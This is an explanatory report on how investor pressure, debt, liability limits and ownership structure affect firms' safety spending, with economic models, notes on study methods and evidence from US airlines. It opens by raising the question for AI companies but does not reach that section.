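# Capital market pressure and safety: evidence from aviation, energy and drugs, and what it means for AI companies

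## What is capital market pressure, and how can its effect on safety be measured?

Capital market pressure is the influence that shareholders, lenders and prospective investors have on a firm's decisions through its share price, its access to money and its managers' pay. This pressure could make a firm less careful when it lists its shares on a stock exchange or takes large sums from investors. An airline might postpone maintenance, a mine might keep its machines running during a safety check, or a drug maker might shorten a test, because investors want a return. Investors could also push firms to be more careful, since accidents cost investors money. Researchers have looked for both effects in aviation, energy, medicine and manufacturing. Either effect could now arise at the companies that build advanced AI, which depend on investors for very large sums.

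### When is safety spending too low?

No firm can prevent every accident, and trying to would cost more than it saved. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the standard economic model of how much care a firm should take. The firm spends an amount *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. If an accident does harm worth *h*, the right level of care minimizes the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm, *x + p(x)h*. Past that point, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

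Safety underinvestment means spending less on preventing harm than would be worthwhile if the firm bore the whole cost of the harm. Suppose a factory can pay $60,000 a year for inspections that cut the yearly chance of a $10 million fire from 2% to 1%. The inspections prevent $100,000 of expected harm a year, so they are worth buying. But if the factory would pay for only half the damage, its expected savings are $50,000 a year, and an owner who counts only the factory's own money will turn the inspections down.

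The half that the factory escapes is external harm, meaning harm to people who have no contract with the firm. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives the example of a homeowner near a smokestack, who buys nothing from the factory and sells it nothing, so no price between them can reflect the dirty air or the doctor's bills. Shavell notes that customers, by contrast, will pay less for a dangerous product if they know its risks, so the firm loses money by being careless. This protection weakens when customers cannot judge the risk.

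Workers fall between the neighbour and the customer. They have a contract and can, in principle, ask for higher pay in a dangerous job. But Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, count part of the harm from workplace accidents as external, because social insurance covers some of the cost and because miners often have few other possible employers.

Courts can make a firm pay for the harm it causes. In Shavell's model, a firm that must always pay for the full harm chooses the right level of care on its own. But actual payments can fall far short of the harm. Chen and Wittry cite opioid settlements in which at least twelve companies agreed to pay more than $65 billion in total, about 4% of what the epidemic costs the American economy in a single year. Some firms are also judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay for all the harm they might cause even if a court ordered them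 to.

If injuries rise after a firm lists its shares, the firm has probably become less careful, but it may still be careful enough, because the previous owner might have spent more on safety than the harm justified. To establish underinvestment, a researcher also needs some idea of what the missing precautions would have cost, or of how much of the harm fell on people who could not make the firm pay.

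### The kinds of owner

A listed firm is a company whose shares trade on a stock exchange. People often call it a "public" company, but "public" can also mean state-owned. Anyone can buy its shares and sell them the same day, and most of its shareholders usually take no part in running it.

Privately held firms have no shares on an exchange, but otherwise they have little in common. A family or founder may own and run the company. Venture capital funds invest in young companies for a share of ownership, expecting most to fail and a few to return many times the investment. In a private equity buyout, an investment fund buys an established company, usually with a lot of borrowed money and a plan to sell it within several years. A privately held mine could therefore belong to a family that has run it for three generations or to an owner who hopes to sell it within five years.

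In a state-owned firm the government has control, and it may want jobs or cheap electricity as well as profit.

Mission-locked firms have a legal structure that limits investors' power to put profit before a stated purpose. The simplest is the non-profit, which may make profits but may not distribute them to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann formulated this test, and CBS Center for Corporate Governance's *What is Enterprise Foundations?* applies it to foundations. A foundation-owned company is an ordinary business in which a foundation holds the controlling stake. The founder gives the shares away irrevocably, and the foundation, which has no owners of its own, must follow its charter. Such a company can still be listed on a stock exchange. At Carlsberg, Maersk and Novo Nordisk, the largest Danish companies of this kind, the foundation keeps shares with full voting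 rights while the public buys shares with limited votes.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) is a looser arrangement. It is a for-profit company whose directors must, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only so far as doing so benefits the stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

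A Delaware court confirmed that difference on July 29, 2026. The board of MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had approved a deal that raised two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the board had passed over deals worth more to them. The court ruled that directors of a PBC who approve a change of control do not have to maximise stockholder value, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026).

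Permission to protect the public is weaker than an obligation, though. The Delaware Code gives the people whom a PBC affects no right to enforce the balance. Only stockholders can sue over it, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth of stock if that is less. Cooley notes that Delaware also made it easier to convert into or out of PBC status in 2020 by dropping the requirement for a supermajority vote. PBC status therefore gives the public little protection if stockholders want only profit, unless a foundation, a trust with a stated purpose or a similar body holds the votes.

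### Three comparisons that get confused

Claims about investors and safety usually rest on one of three comparisons: listed firms with privately held ones, firms short of money with well-funded ones, or profit-seeking firms with those bound to a mission. Each comparison needs its own evidence, because a listed airline can be rich and a non-profit hospital can be nearly bankrupt. Evidence that poor firms skimp on safety therefore doesn't directly show how being listed or seeking profit affects safety.

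The trouble is that real events tend to change more than one thing. These are typical cases.

| Event | Stock exchange listing | Access to money | Profit motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family mining company lists its shares | Gained | Usually easier | Unchanged |
| A private equity fund buys a listed manufacturer with borrowed money | Lost | Usually tighter, because of the debt | Unchanged |
| A listed airline runs short of cash in a recession | Unchanged | Tighter | Unchanged |
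| A for-profit chain buys a non-profit nursing home | Depends on the chain | Depends on the chain | Gained |

Only the airline's recession isolates a single comparison. In the first case, the two changes may even affect safety in opposite directions. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, a study of American coal mines, Gilje and Wittry (2021) point out that listing brings in scattered shareholders who cannot easily see what managers are doing, but also makes it easier to raise capital, which could prevent cuts to safety spending when cash is short. A researcher who compares mines before and after a listing measures only the combined effect, which could be zero even if both effects are large.

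### Counting something that rarely happens

The most serious accidents are too rare for their number to be a reliable measure of safety. The average mine in Gilje and Wittry's data had 0.022 deaths a year, or one death in about 45 years. At that rate, you would expect 11 deaths at 50 mines over a decade, and a single accident could double that number. Chance also plays a large part in whether a neglected roof falls while someone is under it.

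Researchers therefore use proxies, which are more frequent events that should rise and fall with the underlying danger. Coal mines suit this approach unusually well because federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. The average mine in the sample received about 42 citations for safety violations a year. Violations also occur before any harm, so counting them leaves less to luck than counting accidents. In most other American workplaces, inspections are infrequent and irregular, so a low count may only reflect a lack of inspections. Studies of other industries use injuries, aviation incidents that stopped short of a crash, or product recalls.

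All of these measures can mislead. A recall may mean that a factory is bad or that the company tests its products thoroughly and admits to defects. Injury counts consist mostly of minor injuries, and a firm can reduce sprains and cuts while its risk of an explosion grows. Differences in size also distort comparisons. Gilje and Wittry found that listed firms' mines were much bigger than privately held ones, so the listed firms' mines would have had more violations and injuries even if they were equally safe. Researchers need rates, such as injuries per 100 workers, or another adjustment for size.

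Injury figures may also be inaccurate because employers record their own injuries. Workplace health practitioners and others in the field named disincentives for workers and employers as the main factors that may affect the accuracy of those records, according to *Workplace Safety and Health*, a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Workers may fear losing their jobs, and employers may want to keep insurance premiums down. This can bias comparisons between listed and private companies, because small firms are more likely than large ones to under-report and are mostly privately held. A small family firm can look safer than a listed rival because it keeps worse records. For the same reason, injuries may appear to rise when a listed company buys the family firm and installs a proper reporting system. Deaths are much harder to hide, so they are worth checking even though they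 are rare.

### Separating the owner from the firm

Even with perfect records, it would be hard to tell how ownership affects safety, because owners aren't assigned to firms at random. A buyer may choose badly run mines because they have the most room for improvement, or productive mines whose seams happen to be dangerous. Founders choose when to list, often after a run of good years. If listed firms have more accidents, the listing may have caused them, or the listed firms may have acquired riskier sites.

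The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group that underwent an event with the change over the same period in a group that did not. Here is an invented example, in injuries per 100 workers a year:

| | Before the sales | After the sales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines that were sold | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Mines that were not sold | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Estimated effect of a sale | | | **+3** |

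Injuries rose from 6 to 8 at the sold mines but fell by 1 at the unsold mines, perhaps because equipment improved everywhere. The sold mines would presumably have shared in that improvement and gone from 6 to 5 without a sale. The estimated effect of a sale is therefore +3, the difference between 8 and 5. Looking only at the sold mines would give +2.

The method also works when the groups start out different. If the sold mines had gone from 9 injuries to 11, comparing only the later figures (11 against 5) would suggest that the new owners caused 6 extra injuries, even though a gap of 3 existed before the sale. Difference-in-differences subtracts that earlier gap and still gives +3. Gilje and Wittry use a version of this design that follows the same mines through changes of owner, so the depth of the seam and the natural ventilation stay the same.

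The estimate depends above all on the assumption that, without the sales, both groups of mines would have seen the same change. Statisticians call this parallel trends. It fails if buyers chose mines that were already getting worse. Researchers check whether the two groups moved together over several years before the sales. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but it cannot be proved because nobody can observe what would have happened to the sold mines without a sale. The estimate can also depend on whether "the same change" is measured as an amount or a proportion. If the sold mines started at 9 and the others fell from 6 to 5, the same change could be a fall of 1, to 8, or a fall of one sixth, to 7.5. The estimated effect is then +3 or +3.5, and researchers cannot tell from the data which is right.

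A second assumption is *no anticipation*, which *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) defines as units not changing their behaviour ahead of the event. A mine owner who expects to sell has reasons to act early. If the seller stops spending on safety in the last year and injuries rise from 6 to 7 before the sale, the increase to 8 is measured as only +1 and the estimate shrinks to +2. A seller who improves safety before the sale to impress buyers makes the estimate too large.

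Even if both assumptions hold, the +3 is the combined effect of everything that changed with the sale: the owner, the debts, the manager and the way injuries are recorded. Difference-in-differences alone cannot separate a listing effect from a money effect. To do that, a researcher needs a further comparison, such as one between buyers with heavy debts and buyers without.

The two-group, two-period case is well understood (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026, *Difference-in-Differences Designs*). Ownership studies are rarely that simple, because firms are sold in different years. Researchers long handled this with a standard regression that gives every mine and every year its own baseline and adds a single marker for "sold". Econometricians have since shown that this regression partly uses mines sold early as the comparison group for mines sold late. Suppose injuries at a mine sold early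 are still rising by 2 a year when another mine is sold and its injuries rise by 1. Comparing the two mines would suggest that the second sale reduced injuries by 1, although both sales increased them.

Two recent papers give rough estimates of how often this flaw affects published work. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-ran 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers with two newer methods that avoid the flaw. The sign changed in 12.0% of comparisons with one method and 14.9% with the other. Much of that was noise around small effects, and Hull estimates the chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 0.7% to 2.4%. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, did the same for business-school journals, which are closer to the literature on ownership,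 and found that the sign changed in 18.0% to 25.1% of comparisons. That sample has only about 30 papers, so one paper can change the figures substantially. The reversals were concentrated in a few papers and in particular designs, including those where every unit eventually underwent the event. An older ownership study is therefore more reliable if many of its firms never changed hands.

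## Why might investors push safety spending down, or up?

Economists have several explanations of how investors could make a firm less careful, and most of them also apply to unlisted firms. They involve debt, pay, managers who watch the share price, firms that could never pay for the disasters they might cause, and funds that spread their money over many companies. There is also a serious case that investors make firms safer.

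### Managers who watch the share price

Short-termism means giving up a larger gain later for a smaller one now. Critics of the stock market say that shareholders force it on managers by demanding profits every quarter. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that a manager who wants a high share price can have a reason to damage the company's future, even if investors are perfectly rational, when they cannot see what the manager is cutting. Economists used to argue that such a manager had no reason to do this, because investors pay less for a company that is damaging its own future.

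Much safety spending is hard for investors to see. They can tell whether a company has built a new factory, but not whether it has trained the operators properly or replaced a worn valve, because companies report that spending as part of general operating costs. Stein's examples are customer service and pricing, but the model fits any spending that lowers this year's profit, pays off later and is not reported separately.

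Here is a simplified version. A manager cares partly about the current share price, *P*, and partly about the company's long-run value, *V*, and maximises

*aP + (1 − a)V*

where *a* is the weight on the price. Suppose the price rises by *m* dollars for each extra dollar of reported earnings. If the manager cuts hidden safety spending by *s* dollars, reported earnings rise by *s* and the price rises by *ms*. The company keeps the *s* dollars but later loses *k(s)* in repairs, stoppages and compensation, so its long-run value changes by *s − k(s)*. Each further cut costs more than the one before. The manager keeps cutting until the last dollar brings no net gain, which happens when

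*k′(s) = 1 + am/(1 − a)*

Here *k′(s)* is the later cost of the last dollar cut. A manager who ignores the share price (*a* = 0) stops cutting when the last dollar saved costs one dollar later, which is best for the company. With *a* = 0.2 and *m* = 4, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.8/0.8, or 2, so the manager keeps cutting until the last dollar saved costs the company two dollars later.

An *m* of 4 is reasonable. It follows if investors expect 40 cents of each extra dollar of profit to recur every year and discount the future at 10%. In Stein's full model, the manager also collects this year's dividend before selling any shares, which makes the temptation slightly stronger. With the same numbers, the last dollar then costs $2.25 in today's money.

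This happens even when investors expect it. Suppose the manager's best choice is to cut $10 million from the budget, which will cost the company $15 million later. Investors know how managers behave, so they subtract $10 million from the reported profit before they value the shares. The cut doesn't mislead them, but it leaves the company $5 million worse off. A manager who stopped cutting would do worse, though. Reported profit would be $10 million lower, investors would subtract another $10 million for a cut that never happened, and they would undervalue the company by $40 million. At a weight of 0.2, the manager counts that as a loss of $8 million, while the $5 million gain in long-run value counts for only $4 million. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers left the budget alone and investors trusted them, but once investors trusted them, managers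 would gain by cutting.

Stein gives several possible sources of the weight *a*: the threat of a takeover, the need to sell new shares, pay linked to the share price, or shareholders who must sell soon. The pressure therefore need not come from the listing itself, and a private company that needs another round of funding may face more of it than a listed company with plenty of cash.

Stein expected start-ups to feel less pressure over profits, because investors can learn little from current earnings about a product that doesn't exist yet. But if investors base their forecasts on user growth or launch dates instead, start-ups would have the same incentive to make hidden cuts that improve those figures.

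### Firms that cannot pay for a disaster

Stein's manager harms the company, but a firm can also be too careless while doing exactly what is best for its owners, because it cannot lose more than it has. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000.

Suppose a company with $2 billion to lose runs a plant where an accident would do $10 billion of harm. A $30 million safety measure would cut the chance of that accident from 2% to 1%. The measure is worth $100 million to society, which is 1% of $10 billion. But the company would pay at most $2 billion after an accident, so the measure is worth only $20 million to the company, and it declines to spend the $30 million. The measure would make financial sense only for a company with more than $3 billion to lose.

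The same limit can lead a firm to enter a business it should stay out of. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant only because others would bear most of the billions in losses it could cause.

The outcome also depends on the legal rule. The calculation above assumes strict liability, under which the company pays whenever it causes an accident. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court would require the $30 million measure, buying it removes an expected liability of $40 million (2% of $2 billion), so the company now buys it. Shavell proves more generally that negligence produces proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. This result assumes the court knows what the company did and what it should have done, which is easier to establish for a missing valve than for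 poor training.

Insurance is a partial remedy. A company with $2 billion has little reason to buy $10 billion of insurance, since $8 billion of the cover would be for losses it would never have to pay. Governments can require companies to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found drawbacks to both. Minimum asset requirements can keep out firms that ought to operate despite having few assets. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful only when insurers can observe how careful they are, and otherwise weakens their reason to be careful.

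None of this depends on who owns the shares or where they trade. A family firm with $5 million in the bank and a tank of toxic gas is more judgment-proof than a listed chemical company with $50 billion and ten such tanks. If anything, listed firms should be less judgment-proof on this theory, because they tend to be larger.

### Debt and a reputation for quality

Debt reduces what owners have at stake. If lenders supplied $1.5 billion of the company's $2 billion, the owners would lose $500 million in an accident, and the $30 million measure would save them only $5 million. The lenders would lose the rest, so they have a reason to insist on precautions, but they need to be able to see whether the company takes them.

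Customers who cannot judge a product before buying it rely on the maker's reputation, which costs money to maintain now and brings in sales later. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can make a firm's promise of high quality less believable and so reduce the firm's value. Suppose a food company could save $10 million this year by testing less, but would lose $15 million of profit next year once customers found out. A financially healthy company would keep testing. But if the company has an even chance of going bankrupt before then, its owners expect to lose only $7.5 million, so they gain by testing less. Customers who know about the debts may suspect this and stop buying, which makes bankruptcy more likely.

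Maksimovic and Titman also found that debt can help when a firm's assets would fetch a good price in liquidation. Without debt, the owners could ruin the firm's reputation, close it, sell the assets and keep the money. If that money would go to lenders instead, the owners have more reason to keep the firm open and protect its reputation. Debt should therefore do the most damage at firms whose assets are worth little to anyone else.

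### Rewards for what is easy to measure

Investors and managers also have to decide what to reward, and output is easier to count than safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their effort between several tasks. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention away from tasks it doesn't cover. A teacher paid for exam results may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, and a factory worker on piece rates may produce more but take less care of the machines.

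The best bonus depends on how much the tasks compete for a worker's time. Suppose an extra hour that a mine foreman spends on production is worth $100 to the owner, but takes half an hour from safety checks worth $120 an hour. If production is easy to measure and the checks can't be measured, the best bonus for that hour in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is $100 − ½ × $120, or $40. If the checks are worth $200 an hour, the best bonus is zero. They also prove that a fixed wage is best when an unmeasured task is essential and competes directly with the measured one for time.

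A sensible owner would follow this advice, but investors might still get it wrong for two reasons. First, an owner who bears only half the harm from accidents will value the checks at $60 an hour and set the bonus at $70, so the foreman will skip more checks. Second, when managers hold shares, the stock market is part of their bonus scheme. Aghion and Stein (2008) treat a company's choice between faster growth and higher profit margins as a multitasking problem of this kind, in which investors' emphasis can shift over time. A company whose investors prize growth could neglect safety even without pressure over its quarterly profits.

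Holmstrom and Milgrom found that strong rewards for output do less damage when the person who earns them also owns the equipment, because that person pays for the wear. A founder who owns the mine therefore has more reason to maintain the conveyor belt than a salaried manager with a production bonus. They also recommend giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, which supports employing safety inspectors who have a fixed salary and no production target.

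### Investors with many bets

A venture capital fund can take more risk with each company than a founder can, because its money is spread across many companies. Suppose a fund has stakes in 20 companies, and each can either follow a safe plan that will make it worth $50 million or take a gamble with a 10% chance of $1 billion and a 90% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth $100 million on average. If all 20 companies gamble independently, the fund can expect two successes, and the chance of none is only about 12%. A founder whose wealth is all in one company would have a 90% chance of losing everything, and may well prefer the safe plan.

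Society often benefits from such gambles, since many inventions begin as long shots. But suppose each gamble also carries a 5% chance of doing $2 billion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is then $100 million, twice the gamble's $50 million advantage over the safe plan. The founder's caution would have protected the public from this risk, though not by intent. The fund has little reason to count most of the harm, because it can lose no more than it invested.

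The argument also applies to listed companies, because their shareholders usually own many other shares. Gilje and Wittry note that concentrated ownership may limit risk-taking because the owners have fewer ways to share the risk. But founders may enjoy risk more than most people do, in which case outside investors could restrain them. Legal scholars have examined how this conflict between founders and investors affects the boards of venture-backed companies.

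### The case that investors make firms safer

Safety measures often cost a lot up front and pay back over many years, so more of them are worth buying when capital is cheap. Suppose a $1 million ventilation system would save a mine $150,000 a year indefinitely. Those savings are worth almost $1.9 million to an owner who can raise money at 8%, but only $750,000 to one who must pay 20%, so only the first owner would gain financially by buying the system. Listing on a stock exchange usually lowers a company's cost of capital. It can also ease the pressure in Stein's model, because a company with cash in reserve doesn't have to impress investors before its next share sale.

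Large listed firms also have more to lose. A company with $20 billion in assets would buy the $30 million safety measure that the $2 billion company refused. Besides legal damages, Gilje and Wittry point to listed firms' greater reputational risk and to pressure from stockholders and politicians that private owners mostly escape.

Listed firms must also disclose more, which matters because Stein's argument depends on cuts that investors cannot see. If a company has to publish its maintenance backlog, its share price will fall when a manager lets the backlog grow. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader doesn't have to wait for an investment to pay off, because the share price rises as soon as the market recognises the investment's value. Even an investor who plans to sell within days should therefore want a safety repair made, provided that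 other investors will know about it.

Finally, investors can discipline bad managers. Stein describes the opposing view of the economist Michael Jensen, who saw takeover threats and tight budgets as protection against managers who spend shareholders' money on their own preferences. Ignoring costly hazards also wastes shareholders' money, so the threat of a takeover may push managers to address them. Stein replies that investors with limited information cannot cut only the bad spending. When costs fall after a buyout, the cuts may have removed waste, useful precautions or both.

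Private owners have a different reason to be careful. They may live near the mine and know the miners, and Gilje and Wittry suggest that some take personal satisfaction in a safe workplace. But owners vary a lot, and one who doesn't care has no outside shareholders to answer to. Privately held firms might therefore include both the most careful and the most careless.

### Are stock markets short-sighted at all?

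Some scholars doubt that stock market short-termism does much damage. Roe (2020), in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact*, accepts that trading has become faster and investors more aggressive. The average time investors held a share on the New York Stock Exchange fell from about three years in 1980 to one year by the turn of the century. Campaigns by activist investors, who buy large stakes and demand changes, rose from almost none in the early 1990s to about 300 a year.

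Roe argues that if this pressure were crippling American business, national figures would show the damage, and they mostly don't. Corporate research spending kept rising. Companies spent heavily on buying back their own shares, but borrowed about as much at low interest rates. Investment in buildings and equipment fell, but it fell about twice as fast in the rest of the developed world, where stock markets matter less. The five most valuable American companies at the time were technology firms that investors had backed for their long-term prospects.

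Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argues similarly that if decades of warnings about short-termism were right, corporate profits should have suffered by now, and they have not. The Bloomberg columnist Noah Smith objected that Kaplan had ignored evidence from individual firms, according to IFN's *Maybe all that short-term thinking hasn't really hurt companies long term* (2017). Smith's example was *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, by Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, which compared listed American firms with similar private ones. The listed firms invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities. The gap was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news (a high *m* in the model above). *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, by Asker and Ljungqvist, reports that the data on private companies covered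 around 300,000 firm-years (one firm observed for one year) between 2001 and 2011. But Roe cites two other research teams with contrary findings and considers the firm-level literature unsettled.

Firms could be investing far too little even though their share prices tend to rise when they announce new investments. Jensen took these rises as a sign that managers have no reason to hold back, but Stein showed that prices would also rise if managers approved only unusually profitable projects, because each announcement would then be especially good news. Surveys cited in *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* found that firms do demand higher returns from new projects than their cost of capital justifies.

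Roe's national figures have two weaknesses as evidence about safety. First, they cover research, equipment and cash, which investors can see in the accounts, whereas Stein's model predicts cuts in spending that investors can't see. Second, good maintenance at one refinery doesn't protect the people who live beside another. Roe's argument that the economy as a whole loses little when listed firms neglect research, because venture-backed firms can take it up, therefore doesn't apply to safety.

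Roe's other argument, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022), is harder to answer. He distinguishes a company that sacrifices its own future from one that pushes costs onto outsiders, which often isn't short-termism. A firm could leak toxins into an aquifer "year after year" as a deliberate long-term strategy, and more patient shareholders would only help it continue. Similarly, in the simplified model above, even a manager with *a* = 0 counts only the company's own losses in *k(s)*, not the harm to neighbours. Patient shareholders can correct neglect that eventually hurts the firm, but the remaining harm calls for liability, regulation or owners who care about something besides money.

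### What each theory predicts

These explanations point to different firms and different kinds of accident.

| Explanation | Where safety should be worst | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Share-price pressure | Firms about to raise money or facing a takeover, especially where prices react strongly to earnings | Cuts to training and maintenance, but not to visible equipment |
| Judgment-proof firms | Firms with few assets compared with the harm they could do, listed or not | More risk of disaster, with little change in small accidents |
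| Debt and reputation | Firms close to bankruptcy whose assets are worth little to others | Quality falls before customers can notice |
| Rewards for measurable output | Firms with large bonuses for production or growth | Output rises as safety falls |
| Diversified investors | Venture-backed firms and those with scattered shareholders | More rare, severe accidents |
| Benefits of listing | Privately held firms that are short of cash | Safety improves after listing, most of all where money was tight |

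A rise in accidents after firms list on a stock exchange would count against the last explanation but could fit three of the others. Researchers can narrow these down by checking the timing and what happens to output. If safety worsens just before a share sale and recovers afterwards, pressure from the share price is the more likely cause. If it worsens whenever cash runs out, whoever owns the firm, the cause is a shortage of cash. Everyday injuries are a poor test of the judgment-proof theory, because even a nearly bankrupt firm can usually pay compensation for a broken wrist.

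## Do airlines and aircraft makers cut safety when money is short?

Airlines offer an unusually good test of whether a shortage of money makes firms careless. American carriers have to disclose their finances even if they are privately held, and federal investigators log every accident. Most researchers who have compared the two records found that airlines, or at least the smaller ones, have somewhat fewer accidents when they are making money, but some studies found no effect. One study found that accident risk is highest at airlines close to their profit targets and lower at those doing badly.

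### Profits and accidents from 1957 to 1986

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines over 30 years. Rose measured financial health by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax, and safety by the number of accidents. An accident was an event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged the aircraft. The average airline had 1.35 accidents a year, but a fatal one about every six years.

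Accidents are rare and come in whole numbers, so Rose used a Poisson model, a standard way to describe counts of rare events. The expected number of accidents at airline *i* in year *t* is

*E(nᵢₜ) = Dᵢₜ × exp(βXᵢₜ)*

Here *D* is the number of departures in thousands, *X* is a list of the airline's characteristics, and *β* is the weight on each. The list includes the airline's average flight length, its total miles flown to date (a measure of experience), the share of its flights that were international, and whether it was an Alaskan carrier. Alaskan carriers had about three and a half times as many accidents per flight as comparable airlines elsewhere. A separate baseline for each year accounts for improvements in technology and changes in regulation. The list also includes the operating margin from the year before, because a crash costs money and low profits in the same year could be a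 result of the accident rather than its cause.

When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), it had about 7% fewer accidents the following year. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer accident every 40 years for an airline with 100,000 flights a year. The estimate was only 1.8 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance.

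The estimated link between profits and accidents became larger and more precise when Rose gave each airline its own baseline, which compares an airline's more profitable years with its less profitable ones. The link therefore can't arise just because some airlines have managers who are good at both making profits and preventing accidents.

The effect was strongest at small airlines (fewer than 75,000 departures a year), where a five-point rise in the margin went with 10% to 13% fewer accidents. At medium-sized airlines, the drop was about 9% in the version with separate baselines, and the effect was unclear otherwise. Rose found no clear effect at the six largest carriers, which included American, Delta and United. But because there were so few accidents, Rose couldn't rule out that the effect was the same at airlines of all sizes.

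Rose had far more incidents to study than accidents. Incidents, which are hazards that stop short of an accident, occurred 87 times per million departures, compared with about three accidents. In the data for 1981 to 1986, a five-point rise in the margin was associated with about 20% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 10% to 12% fewer at medium-sized ones, according to Rose's later review, *Fear of Flying?* (1991). At the largest airlines, incidents rose with profits. This time the differences between the size groups were statistically significant.

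However, incident reports are less reliable than accident records. They show almost no incidents on international flights, probably in part because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American safety regulator, heard less about what happened abroad. If struggling airlines also reported fewer of their incidents, the true effect of low profits at small airlines would be larger than the estimate. For the largest airlines, the odd result could mean they reported more fully in good years.

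Rose suggested several reasons why size might matter. Large airlines can borrow more easily or draw on their own reserves, customers and insurers know more about their safety, and the FAA may watch them more closely. Rose could not separate these explanations with the data, or tell whether small airlines were cutting safety because they had no cash or because their owners had little left to lose.

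### Why other researchers got different answers

Four years before Rose's study, the economist Devra Golbe published one that found no significant link between profits and accidents. Golbe's data covered 11 airlines between 1963 and 1970, which is a small sample for such rare events. All 11 were large carriers, for which Rose later found no clear effect. When Rose split the longer record into ten-year periods, the estimated effect of profits kept the same sign, but the standard errors doubled. An effect of the size Rose reported would be easy to miss in Golbe's data.

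Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, raised a different problem. An airline that skimps on maintenance looks more profitable until something goes wrong, so the operating margin is a questionable measure of financial health. They used debt instead, and their results were mixed, according to Phillips and Sertsios (2011), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*

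The objection is sound, but it doesn't account for Rose's result. If airlines had raised their profits by neglecting maintenance, high profits would have preceded more accidents. Rose found fewer, so this bias would have hidden part of the effect. It may help explain why Dionne and colleagues found that higher profits went with more accidents at small Canadian carriers. According to Groff (2008), in *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty*, Dionne and colleagues also found that carriers that spent more on maintenance per departure had fewer accidents. A carrier that saved on maintenance could therefore have had both higher profits and more accidents. Reviewers disagree on how to read the Canadian study, though. *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025) lists it among those that link better finances to fewer accidents.

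Bond ratings avoid part of the problem, because rating agencies judge whether a company will be able to pay its debts in future. *Financial health and airline safety* (Noronha and Singal, 2004) found that a rating one full letter grade higher went with a 10% lower probability of a mishap. This seems to contradict Rose's finding that money mattered least at large airlines, since only the largest airlines issue bonds. But Noronha and Singal compared different airlines rather than following the same airline through good and bad times. Phillips and Sertsios point out that good managers could have earned their airlines both the better rating and the better safety record. Comparing ratings across airlines doesn't account for that explanation, whereas Rose did so by giving each airline its own baseline.

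*Financial condition, safety investment and accident propensity in the US airline industry* (Wang, Hofer and Dresner, 2013) tested together whether airlines in poor financial condition spend less on safety and whether lower spending leads to more accidents. It also allowed for accidents to influence later spending, since an airline that has just had a crash may spend more on safety, which makes the spending look ineffective in a simple comparison. Safety spending reduced accidents, but an airline's financial condition affected neither its safety spending nor its accidents. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that American airlines cut safety when money is short.

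Regulation may explain why the effect is so hard to find. An airline short of cash still cannot legally fly if it skips required inspections. Owners of a failing airline may also have less reason to gamble with safety than the theory of limited liability suggests. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) notes that failing airlines tend to merge or sell themselves, and accidents would reduce what a buyer would pay.

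### Close to bankruptcy, and in it

Accidents were too rare to analyse, so Phillips and Sertsios studied late flights and lost or delayed baggage at 21 listed American airlines from 1997 to 2008. No regulator forces airlines to deliver baggage on time. For each quarter, the researchers used an airline's share price and debts to estimate the probability that it would go bankrupt in the next quarter. They then compared airlines in three conditions.

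| | No risk of default | 60% risk of default | In bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled bags per 1,000 passengers | 5.8 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Average delay of late flights, in minutes | 52 | 65 | 43 |

Service got worse as bankruptcy approached and recovered once bankruptcy began. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating and postpone paying most creditors while it reorganises. Managers then have to persuade a judge that the company can survive, which gives them a reason to win back customers. Before bankruptcy, they may care more about getting through the next few months.

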